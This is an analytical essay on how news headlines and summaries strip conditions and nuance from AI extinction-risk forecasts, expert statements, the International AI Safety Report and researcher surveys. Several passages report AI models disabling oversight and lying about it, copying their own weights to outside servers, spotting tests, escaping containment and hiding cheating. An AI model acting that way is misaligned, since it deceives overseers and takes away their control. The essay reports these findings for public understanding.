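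The main text has no probabilities, but in a footnote he puts the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He says these numbers express his subjective beliefs and roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he has no model that yields precise or stable estimates. The footnote makes "meaningful risk" much easier to interpret.

News reports varied in how they handled the two "ifs". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted both sentences in full. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* also kept the condition. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* left the condition out of its headline about AI killing most people but included it in the article. Chivers's Semafor article, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*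 (2026), quoted "Most people could die" without the "if" before it. All four left out the footnote and gave neither the 4% nor the 15%. Mint and Raj quoted a copy of the statement on X, so they may not have seen the footnote.

It is unclear whether including the numbers would have helped readers. Axios points out that inside a lab a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Readers might therefore have taken 4% for a measured failure rate, which the second half of the footnote was meant to prevent. But uncertainty about a risk doesn't make it reassuring. Sensible passengers would still avoid a flight if its chance of crashing might be 1% or might be 15%.

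By November Christiano was more worried, and headlines reported his views less carefully. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as telling an interviewer that the situation looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He said the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. His comparison gave only a rough size, and his September figure of 4% would also have fit it, since 4% is four times 1% but 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He did point to new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month, and his estimate had probably risen, but his words don't establish a precise move from 4% to 10%, despite the headline.

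About a week before that interview, Christiano had given a lecture in Toronto. According to Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, he said that if people tried to build AI as quickly as they could, in the easiest way they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip". Wilkins's article opens by suggesting that a coin toss may be the best odds anyone gets of averting a takeover in the next year or so. This opening presents as a best case the odds that Christiano gave for the most reckless way of developing AI, and it adds a time frame that isn't in the quoted sentence.

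Christiano did give a one-year figure in the lecture, "maybe 20 percent", for AI problems that stop people from going about life normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. The headline kept death, slavery and the year, but left out the 20% and the collateral damage. Christiano's coin-flip estimate assumed a race without precautions, while 10% was his overall view. Someone who saw Wilkins's article and Constantin's headline on consecutive days could reasonably have thought that he had changed his mind overnight, from a coin flip to 10%.

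### Marcus Williams's 70%

The highest number that September came from Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI. The Hindi news channel Aaj Tak described in detail how it came about in *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?* ("Could the human world end in 3 years?"). Williams first wrote on social media that the risk of human extinction in the coming years was very high if there was no effective regulation and the big AI companies did not agree to slow down. When someone asked him for a percentage, he said 70% over the next three years and repeated the condition. He added that regulation and a slowdown were both still quite possible.

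Aaj Tak's headline included the 70% and the three years but left out the condition. The article began with the condition, described the figure as Williams's personal assessment, not a scientific prediction, and explained that he was not saying the world would end in three years. It also compared his number with lower ones from other researchers. Someone who saw only the headline, though, would have come away with nearly the opposite of his message, which was that people could still prevent this.

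Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reported the estimate with its condition in an endnote. Klainerman is a mathematician who considers fears of extinction widely exaggerated, so he had no motive to make Williams sound reasonable. In the same note, he points out that Geoffrey Irving, another AI researcher, had put the risk of extinction at about 50% without specifying a time horizon. Without Irving's time horizon and Williams's view of the odds of regulation, readers can't tell which of them is more worried, even though 70% and 50% look like a modest disagreement.

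Williams's condition is also vague. He gave no figure for the risk that would remain in a regulated world, and it is unclear how strict the rules or how long the slowdown would have to be. But people could still tell from the condition what he wanted them to do.

### Why the conditions disappear

A condition can be very short, so lack of space may not explain why forecasts lose theirs. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and four of the six words in that title are the condition. "Anyone" is well chosen because it implies that a careful company would fail as surely as a careless one. But the title leaves out a qualification. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* restates the argument as being about superhuman AI that labs build "with present methods". A person who thinks that researchers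 will eventually find a safe method could accept the book's argument and still believe that its title is false.

Yudkowsky and Soares also had an advantage over Clifford and Christiano because they could choose their own six-word title. In the news reports, the condition was mostly lost between the article and the headline. Cuthbertson, Constantin, Mint and Aaj Tak all included it in the text, so the reporters had evidently understood it. These few reports can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that explaining conditional probability to reporters would not fix much while headlines omit the "if".

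A condition can be lost even when the speaker states it first. Christiano's podcast remark put "human level" at the end, where it was easy to cut. In the Toronto lecture he began with "if", but that condition disappeared too. He took nearly 40 words, or about 15 seconds at an ordinary speaking pace, to get from the "if" to the coin flip, so a nine-second sound bite could not have included both.

Whether a forecast keeps its condition seems to depend more on how far apart the two are than on which comes first. Clifford's "if" was in a different sentence from his "kill many humans". In Christiano's written statement, the sentence about most people dying began with "If that happens", and "that" referred to the previous sentence. An editor with room for only the second sentence had to print an unexplained "that" or cut the opening clause, which left "most people could die". Interviewers add to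 the distance when they ask for a percentage after the speaker has explained the conditions, because the number is then in a separate answer. Williams sensibly repeated his condition alongside the figure, which is probably why Aaj Tak and Klainerman both included it.

A speaker can go further and make the condition part of the sentence's subject, as in "An unregulated AI race has a 70% chance of killing us all within three years." This is as alarming as anything in the headlines and fits easily into nine seconds. An editor could still cut "unregulated", but would have to change the subject to do it.

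## One sentence or a long report: two ways of stating what experts agree on

Clifford and Christiano were speaking for themselves, mostly in reply to interviewers. A group that wants to tell the public what its members agree on can choose every word beforehand, but it has to decide how much to include. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. The same year, the British government commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition runs to 220 pages.

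### Twenty-two words

The statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and the rest of the sentence places that task beside work on other dangers to whole societies, with pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Reading the full statement aloud takes just under nine seconds, about as long as the average sound bite in American election coverage, so a broadcaster could air all of it.

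The center released it on 30 May 2023. Roose (2023) reported in The New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei), and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award with Yann LeCun. LeCun did not sign, and neither did the leaders of Meta, where he then worked.

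DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the statement had a preamble more than twice as long as the statement itself. According to the preamble, people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and the statement was meant to open up discussion. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many others shared their fears in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. The list of names therefore mattered at least as much as the wording, because the main news was who was worried.

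The sentence specifies an outcome, extinction, but no probability, date or mechanism, and no policy beyond making the problem a priority. The center left these out because it wanted a text that could unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks and how to prevent them. Hendrycks said that the center had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would have diluted the message.

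Someone could sign the statement whether they put the chance of extinction at 50% or 0.1%. Even a 0.1% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive amounts to about eight million expected deaths, which is reason enough to work on the problem. Signatories might also fear different things, such as AI escaping human control or terrorists using it to design a virus, and want different responses, such as a worldwide ban or only more research. Almost any added detail would have reduced the number of signatures. "A 10% risk this century", for example, would have excluded people who put the risk at 1% or 50%.

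For the same reason, the list doesn't show how likely the signatories thought extinction was. It also doesn't show what share of all AI researchers agreed with them, since it leaves out everyone who declined to sign or never saw the text. Surveys measure that share better, although they have problems too.

### How the press used the sentence

Many news organisations printed the sentence in full, but their headlines often kept only the most frightening part. Roose, DW and the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) all had "risk of extinction" in the headline, and none mentioned a global priority. This turned a recommendation about what governments should work on into a warning about what might happen. ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* kept nearly the whole sentence but dropped "mitigating", so its literal meaning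 was that the risk of extinction itself should be a global priority, though readers would have understood what was meant. Bova, in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, quoted the sentence exactly and followed it with "Yikes."

The organisers were responsible for some of the exaggeration. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed only that reducing the risk from AI should be a priority alongside preventing nuclear war. "On scale with" suggests that the two dangers are equally large, and a reader could take that to mean equally likely, which many signatories may not have believed.

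The statement did make the subject easier to discuss in public. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". Karine Jean-Pierre, who had laughed at Peter Doocy's questions two months earlier, said when asked about the statement that people had to mitigate AI's risks before they could seize its opportunities. Her reply was hardly more specific than her earlier answers, but it was serious. It probably helped that the heads of three AI companies had signed the statement, which made it harder to laugh at than a single essay.

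### Three objections

Some critics found the statement too vague. Roose noted that researchers sometimes stop short of explaining how AI would cause disruption on such a scale, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) attributed the brevity to disagreement among the signatories about what the threat might look like. Hendrycks's reply about diluting the message is a better defense for leaving out policies than for leaving out mechanisms, since one example of a mechanism would have taken only a few words. When journalists asked, he gave examples that people who saw only the statement would have missed. In an email quoted by Bova, he listed several routes to disaster, including AI that helps someone create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics.

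Critics also objected that the warning served the companies. Columbia Journalism Review summarised the charge that industry leaders were exaggerating the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible, while continuing to push a technology that already did harm. Hendrycks replied that these leaders were saying in public what they had already said in private. Altman had also asked a Senate committee for regulation two weeks earlier, though self-interest could explain that as well. The charge is weakest against signatories such as Hinton, who had left Google that month and said he did so to speak more freely about the dangers.

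A better test came in September 2025, when more than 200 scientists and politicians called for binding international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) pointed out that Altman and Amodei did not sign. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive had not signed either, although senior employees of all three companies had. This fits the suspicion that company heads will sign a warning as long as it commits them to nothing. It doesn't prove it, because the text didn't specify where the lines should be, and someone who sincerely fears extinction could refuse to endorse rules that nobody has written.

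The linguist Emily Bender argued that talk of extinction distracted people from what the companies were already doing, including "data theft", heavy energy use and the spread of biased systems. The Center for AI Safety had anticipated this in its press release, where it called it "crucial" to address the harms people were already experiencing. Hendrycks added that societies can manage several risks at once. That is a good answer for governments, which have many departments, but it is less convincing for a news item with room for one sentence, because the one-sentence statement mentions only extinction. The preamble referred to a "broad spectrum" of AI risks, but an editor could easily leave it out.

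John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, told Columbia Journalism Review that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take AI's dangers seriously and start managing them. His interviewer pointed out that Manhattan Project veterans had founded the Bulletin, so there was a precedent for people warning about something they had helped to build.

### A report that records disagreement

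The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared body of evidence on advanced AI. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to lead the work and provided a secretariat, according to the UK government (2025). An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union, nominated members of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition, which the United States declined to back.

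The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for contributors, who must state clearly where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. They may not recommend policies. If panel members cannot agree, the chair decides, and those who still object can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. Bengio's contributors therefore had to describe the kind of disagreement that the 2023 statement left out. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says near the start that its 96 experts "continue to disagree on several questions", some of them major.

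In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) show how confident they are mostly through phrases such as "early evidence", "some experts" or "it remains unclear". They also list the gaps in the evidence for each risk. The evidence is robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, while for risks that depend on future systems it comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Where forecasting is especially hard, they describe several possibilities, including four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

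The report gives no probability for loss of control, the part closest to the 2023 statement. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. It says expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly", with some experts calling it implausible and others thinking that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. The report attributes this disagreement to different predictions about three conditions, all necessary for such a catastrophe: AI has the ability to undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

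The evidence on ability was mixed. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied files it had been led to believe were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to new servers. But AI agents still failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress, and Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control. They also judged that there was not enough evidence to tell whether the early signs would grow into a real danger.

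The 2026 edition is far more informative than the 2023 statement, but it went out of date much sooner. The statement doesn't describe existing AI, so new models can't make it obsolete. The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025. On 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that AI agents had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. The report's contributors had expected this problem. They published an update between the two full editions and argued that the field was moving too fast for one report a year, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published when the 2026 edition came out.

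### Headlines about the 2026 edition

Some of the shortening happened before journalists were involved. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) listed six key highlights: capabilities, adoption, deepfakes, biological weapons, cyberattacks and safeguards. Loss of control was not among them, although the highlight on safeguards mentioned that some models can tell when people are testing them. The release also said that AI had completed some programming tasks that would take a person several hours, while the report's own list of key developments gave a figure of about half an hour. The figures probably differ because the report's sentence includes the word "reliably" and the release does not.

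MLex's *AI risks grow as mitigation solutions struggle to keep up, scientists say* (2026) resembles a passage in the report's executive summary headed "Real-world evidence for several risks is growing". But evidence can grow while a risk stays the same, just as recorded crime can rise because the police have started counting it properly. MLex's wording does have some support in the press release, where Bengio, the report's chair, said that the models' potential risks had leapt along with their capabilities and that safeguards were lagging behind. The headline summarises his comment fairly, but it reflects the report more loosely.

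The full headline of heise online's article *AI Safety Report 2026* includes the words "Existing AI safety practices are insufficient". In the report's executive summary, Bengio and colleagues wrote that technical safeguards "are improving but still show significant limitations". "Insufficient" is defensible, because they also wrote that current techniques can't make AI reliable enough for many high-stakes uses. But the headline leaves out the improvement, which might change a reader's view of what to do next. heise online also wrote that the risk of losing control "still exists", which suggests a present danger, whereas Bengio and colleagues wrote in the executive summary that current systems lack the capabilities for it.

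ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] "인류 통제 벗어날 수도"…세계 석학들이 보낸 적색 경보* went further. In English, the headline is roughly "'Could escape human control': a red alert from the world's leading scholars". "Could" is compatible with the report, but the headline leaves out the sceptics and the finding about current systems. The article also gives only one side of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". They warn that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and that those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. ZDNet Korea kept only the danger of waiting and inferred that governments should act pre-emptively, which made the report appear to recommend a policy when it makes no recommendations.

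Some readers got a summary of a summary. Milmo's (2026) Guardian article, *'Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions'*, picked out seven points under a headline about present-day harms. Antena 3's *„Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari* retold that article in Romanian, and Anews' *Global AI security report warns of alarming risks* (2026) covered many of the same points. Bengio had written in his foreword that the pace of progress raised "daunting challenges", but that working with so many experts had left him hopeful. The Anews article left out the hope and called the challenges "frightening", a change of adjective that looks like an accident of translation.

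Anews made a more serious change to the claim about jobs. Antena 3 explained that the length of programming task AI can complete had been doubling every seven months. It said that if this continued, systems could handle tasks lasting several days by 2030, and AI would then become a real threat to jobs. Anews reported only "a significant employment threat by 2030". It left out the condition, as the headlines about Clifford had, and also the disagreement among economists that Bengio and colleagues describe.

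A brief summary of the report can still convey the disagreement among experts. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, states in one sentence that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely. This is easier for the blog because its specialist readers don't need a frightening headline to start reading.

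A viewer who knows Bengio as the report's chair could also easily take his speech to the Security Council for the agreed view of more than 100 experts. The speech was much more alarmed than the report, with talk of an "unprecedented threat", partly because of new incidents and partly because he was free to argue for action, which the report's rules forbid. The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent its chair's views, and Transformer noted when he was speaking as a researcher instead.

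### When a short text makes a demand

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that people could develop such systems safely and controllably, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. More than 50,000 people eventually signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

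The full text is 30 words long and takes 12 seconds to say. The demand comes first and takes four seconds. The two conditions for lifting the ban follow, where they are easy to cut. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) left both conditions out of its headline and included only the scientific one in its opening paragraphs. The headline of The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* left out the demand and focused on who was making it, though the article gave both conditions. Even a signatory writing in Asia Times called the text an "unequivocal call for a global ban" before quoting the part that says when the ban could end.

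Leaving out the conditions might make little practical difference for years, because experts are a long way from a broad consensus on safety and a ban that lasts until they reach one could be very long. But the conditions affect how reasonable the proposal sounds. Someone who would reject a permanent ban might accept one that ends when scientists and the public are satisfied.

In a letter published on 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, made a narrower request. They wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would also keep a register of serious security incidents and eventually make it public. The scientists said developers should keep such models disconnected from outside networks until stronger arrangements existed. The letter followed incidents in which AI models had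 broken into outside systems, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Six technology companies had signed a White House accord on safety a month earlier, but its measures were voluntary, and the scientists thought that wasn't enough.

Demands this specific can get specific answers. Four days before the letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. That contradicts the scientists' view that the world needs a new body, and a journalist could ask both sides for evidence. It would have been hard to contradict the 2023 statement without saying that preventing extinction shouldn't be a priority.

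LeCun did not sign this time either. He had argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and had little to do with existential risk. The scientists who signed partly agreed with him about the cause, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Someone could accept LeCun's explanation and still want containment standards, since standards are a common response to engineering failures. A news item that mentions only who signed and who refused would make their disagreement look larger than it was.

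Some coverage of the letter kept more of the proposal than others. CNA's headline made the body sound as if it would oversee advanced AI in general. *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026), from the Turkish software site Tamindir, described all three proposals and praised the reporting requirement, comparing it to the open investigation of air accidents. Constantin's *'We're creating alien beings'* (2026) mentioned the letter below a headline taken from Hinton's interview with the Guardian. That phrase makes a better headline than "containment standards", but it contains no proposal for readers to support or oppose.

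### Quoted whole, or summarised by someone else

In 2023, an Australian reading ABC and a German reading DW could see the same 22 words, because the statement was short enough to quote in full. They could learn from it that many prominent people were worried, but not how worried to be themselves. The International AI Safety Report is much more useful for that, but few people will read its 220 pages. Most will see a summary, and what they learn about losing control of AI will depend on which one. The official highlights left it out, ZDNet Korea put it in the headline, and Inside Privacy included the experts' disagreement about it.

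A long report can reduce this problem by including its own quotable sentence. "Today's AI can't escape human control, and experts disagree widely about whether later systems will" takes about six seconds to say and would have been a fair summary in February 2026. The first half would have needed rewording by September, when Bengio was describing escaped agents to the Security Council.

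## How survey results become "half of AI researchers"

A list of signatures can't show what share of AI researchers fear extinction, but researchers can try to measure it with a survey. The best-known series is from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences four times since 2016. Its results are the source of a claim that has circulated since 2023, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. The claim is partly true, but the respondents answered a broader question, and whether "half" is right depends on which version of the question one counts and on who replied.

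### The question and the headlines of January 2024

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. One question was how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline given. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

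"Disempowerment" covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs. Someone who put extinction at 1% and disempowerment without extinction at 4% would have answered 5%. A headline about a 5% chance of extinction would overstate that person's extinction estimate by a factor of five.

In its blog summary, AI Impacts kept the broader meaning with the phrase "human extinction or similar", which is only two words longer than "human extinction" and much closer to the survey question.

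Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* left out disempowerment, and its opening sentence added that AI would "become uncontrollable". This combined the 5% figure with wording from a separate version of the question, which asked a different random group about humans being unable to control AI and had a median answer of 10%. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gave the outcome in full but called 5% the mean. The mean was more than three times as high, so this mistake made the respondents seem less worried than they were.

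According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines that month all said roughly that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That makes 5% sound like a consensus, when it was only the median answer. Using the same data, Kauk (2026) found in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

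The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* came closer with "5% or greater", since a median of 5% means that at least half the respondents answered 5% or more. In the article, Grace said that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was much more telling than the exact percentage. That is a sensible reading given how widely the answers varied, but the headlines led with the percentage.

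The same survey could have produced optimistic headlines. Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. A person can expect AI to turn out well and still think the risk is far too high. The first survey, in 2016, showed a similar pattern. Researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

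### Where "half" came from

In a widely shared talk in March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction because people could not control AI. Later that month they repeated the figure in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The three wrote that more than 700 people had been surveyed, and they added disempowerment in brackets to the mention of extinction. They compared humanity's situation to boarding a plane that half its engineers gave a 10% chance of crashing.

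The claim about "half of AI researchers" was based on AI Impacts' 2022 survey. The survey had 738 respondents, but only 162 of them answered the question about failing to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, so the "half" referred to at least 81 people who answered 10% or more.

The small number of answers undermines the "half" claim less than critics have suggested. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that people did not skip the extinction questions. The organisers showed each one to a randomly chosen fraction of respondents to fit more questions into the survey. A random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points for a result near 50%. "Half" is therefore a rough but meaningful estimate, and the figure for everyone who took the survey might have been 42% or 58%.

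The choice of question matters more. Another random group of about the same size got the general version, which covered extinction or disempowerment from AI for any reason, and their median was 5%. That is lower than the median for the question about failing to control AI, even though the general risk can't be smaller, since such a failure is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Chance may explain some of the gap. Naming a cause may also have made the disaster easier to imagine. Harris and Raskin used the version with the higher answer, but "half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance" would have been just as well supported.

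The same survey contained better evidence for the "half of AI researchers" claim. Every respondent was also asked to estimate the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, and close to half of those who answered (48%) put it at 10% or more. A quarter of those who answered put it at zero, but that figure did not become a slogan.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A writer could honestly have described that result as either "half" or "fewer than four in ten".

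### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, the month a researcher's resignation from Anthropic put extinction back in the news. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, described the results in detail. The organisers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed the answers of 1,580. On the general question, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

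The organisers also pooled 1,489 people's answers to three versions of the question. The mean was 18.2%, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gave the same median and a rounded mean of 18%. So the claim from 2023 was now accurate for the people who replied, as long as it included disempowerment. Portfolio's one-line summary included disempowerment.

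The median had doubled since 2023, but writing that researchers' fears had doubled would exaggerate a real change. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, or by about an eighth. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a median can jump from one round number to the next when a few people change their answers. Suppose that 45 of 100 people say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, so that the median is 5%. If six of them move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, although the other 94 have not changed their answers.

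The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they could not reflect that summer's incidents with escaped AI agents. Readers who saw the results alongside September's news could easily have mistaken them for a reaction to it. Researchers' views may have changed a good deal since they answered, and the survey can't show in which direction.

The organisers' own announcement contained a smaller exaggeration. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* called the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers "conducted at the time", but the same page listed 2,778 respondents for the 2023 survey.

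### Four accurate headlines

The pooled results from 2024 support four headlines, all true of the people who answered. "Catastrophe" here means extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

| Headline | Result behind it | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe | 51% answered 10% or more | The field is alarmed |
| Nearly half of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe below 10% | 49% answered less than 10% | Many experts are fairly relaxed |
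| AI researchers' average estimate of catastrophe is worse than Russian roulette | The mean was 18.2%, and one bullet in six chambers is 16.7% | Disaster is frighteningly close |
| Three in four AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe below 25% | 74% answered less than 25% | The worriers are a minority |

The two headlines about 10% describe the same split, so an editor can choose either without changing a number. The last headline sounds the most reassuring because "below" makes readers think of small numbers, even though a 24% chance of catastrophe would be appalling. It also leaves out that one researcher in four put the chance at 25% or higher.

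The Russian roulette headline depends on the mean, which a few very high answers can pull up. The mean is still useful because if one expert in ten is nearly certain of disaster, a government would want to know, and the median wouldn't show it. But readers are likely to take "average" to mean that a typical researcher says 18%, when half of them gave 10% or less.

A fairer headline would include the disagreement, for example "AI researchers split on catastrophe: half say under 10%, a quarter say 25% or more". It is longer than the others but takes only about six seconds to read aloud.

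The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* had a headline saying that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of advanced AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same survey, reported that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. If so, the Playtech.ro figure is lower because it left out the most worried respondents, those who wanted a complete stop.

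Playtech.ro reported that 30.4% of respondents to the Cybernews survey found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Here too, a headline could say "three in ten" or "almost two-thirds". With only 103 respondents, either figure could be off by nine or ten points through chance alone.

### How the wording moves the answer

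A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question is worded. AI Impacts looks for these effects by giving different versions of a question to random groups, and the largest ones it has found concern timing. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some people in which year the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task would reach 50%, and asked others how likely this was by particular years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's.

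Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" made an even larger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues did not know why they were 69 years apart, though the questions also differed in other ways. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey.

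Compared with this, the risk answers look stable. Grace points out that in 2023 the medians for four differently worded questions, including one that asked only about the next hundred years, were all 5% or 10%. She concludes that the median researcher puts at least a 5% chance on extinction or something similar. The results support that conclusion, but they support "half say at least 10%" much less well, because that claim holds only for the questions where the median was 10%.

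Survey answers look very different when people are asked what worries them instead of how likely something is. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, according to Portfolio, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes a University College London survey of 4,260 researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024. Only 3% mentioned existential risk when they could name their main concern in their own words.

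"Only 3% of AI researchers worry most about extinction" and "half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar" can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening in the distant future and still worry more about fraud, which is certain to happen this year. As Portfolio points out, the two figures also come from surveys with different samples and methods. A journalist who reports only one of them is choosing how frightening the story will be, perhaps without noticing.

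### The people who did not reply

The most serious objection to the AI Impacts surveys is non-response bias: people who ignored the invitation may differ from those who answered, and a bigger sample doesn't correct for that. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results on a forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter called lilly objected that only 15% of those invited had taken part. Lilly argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI's risks, so they may have been less likely to open the survey and would have given lower estimates of the risk.

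The problem became harder to dismiss in 2024, when the response rate fell to 10%, about the same as in Field's survey. The 51% who gave at least a 10% chance were about 760 people, or fewer than 4% of the addresses that AI Impacts wrote to.

Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply to the survey as everyone else. If *h* is their share of all those invited, their share of respondents is 2*h* / (2*h* + 1 − *h*). Setting that equal to 0.51 gives *h* ≈ 0.34, so "half of AI researchers" would really be about a third. If they were half as likely to reply, the true share would be about 68%. For the true share to be as low as 10%, they would have to have been more than nine times as likely to reply as the rest. Non-response could therefore easily make "half" wrong, but concern would be rare only if the difference in response rates were extraordinarily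 large.

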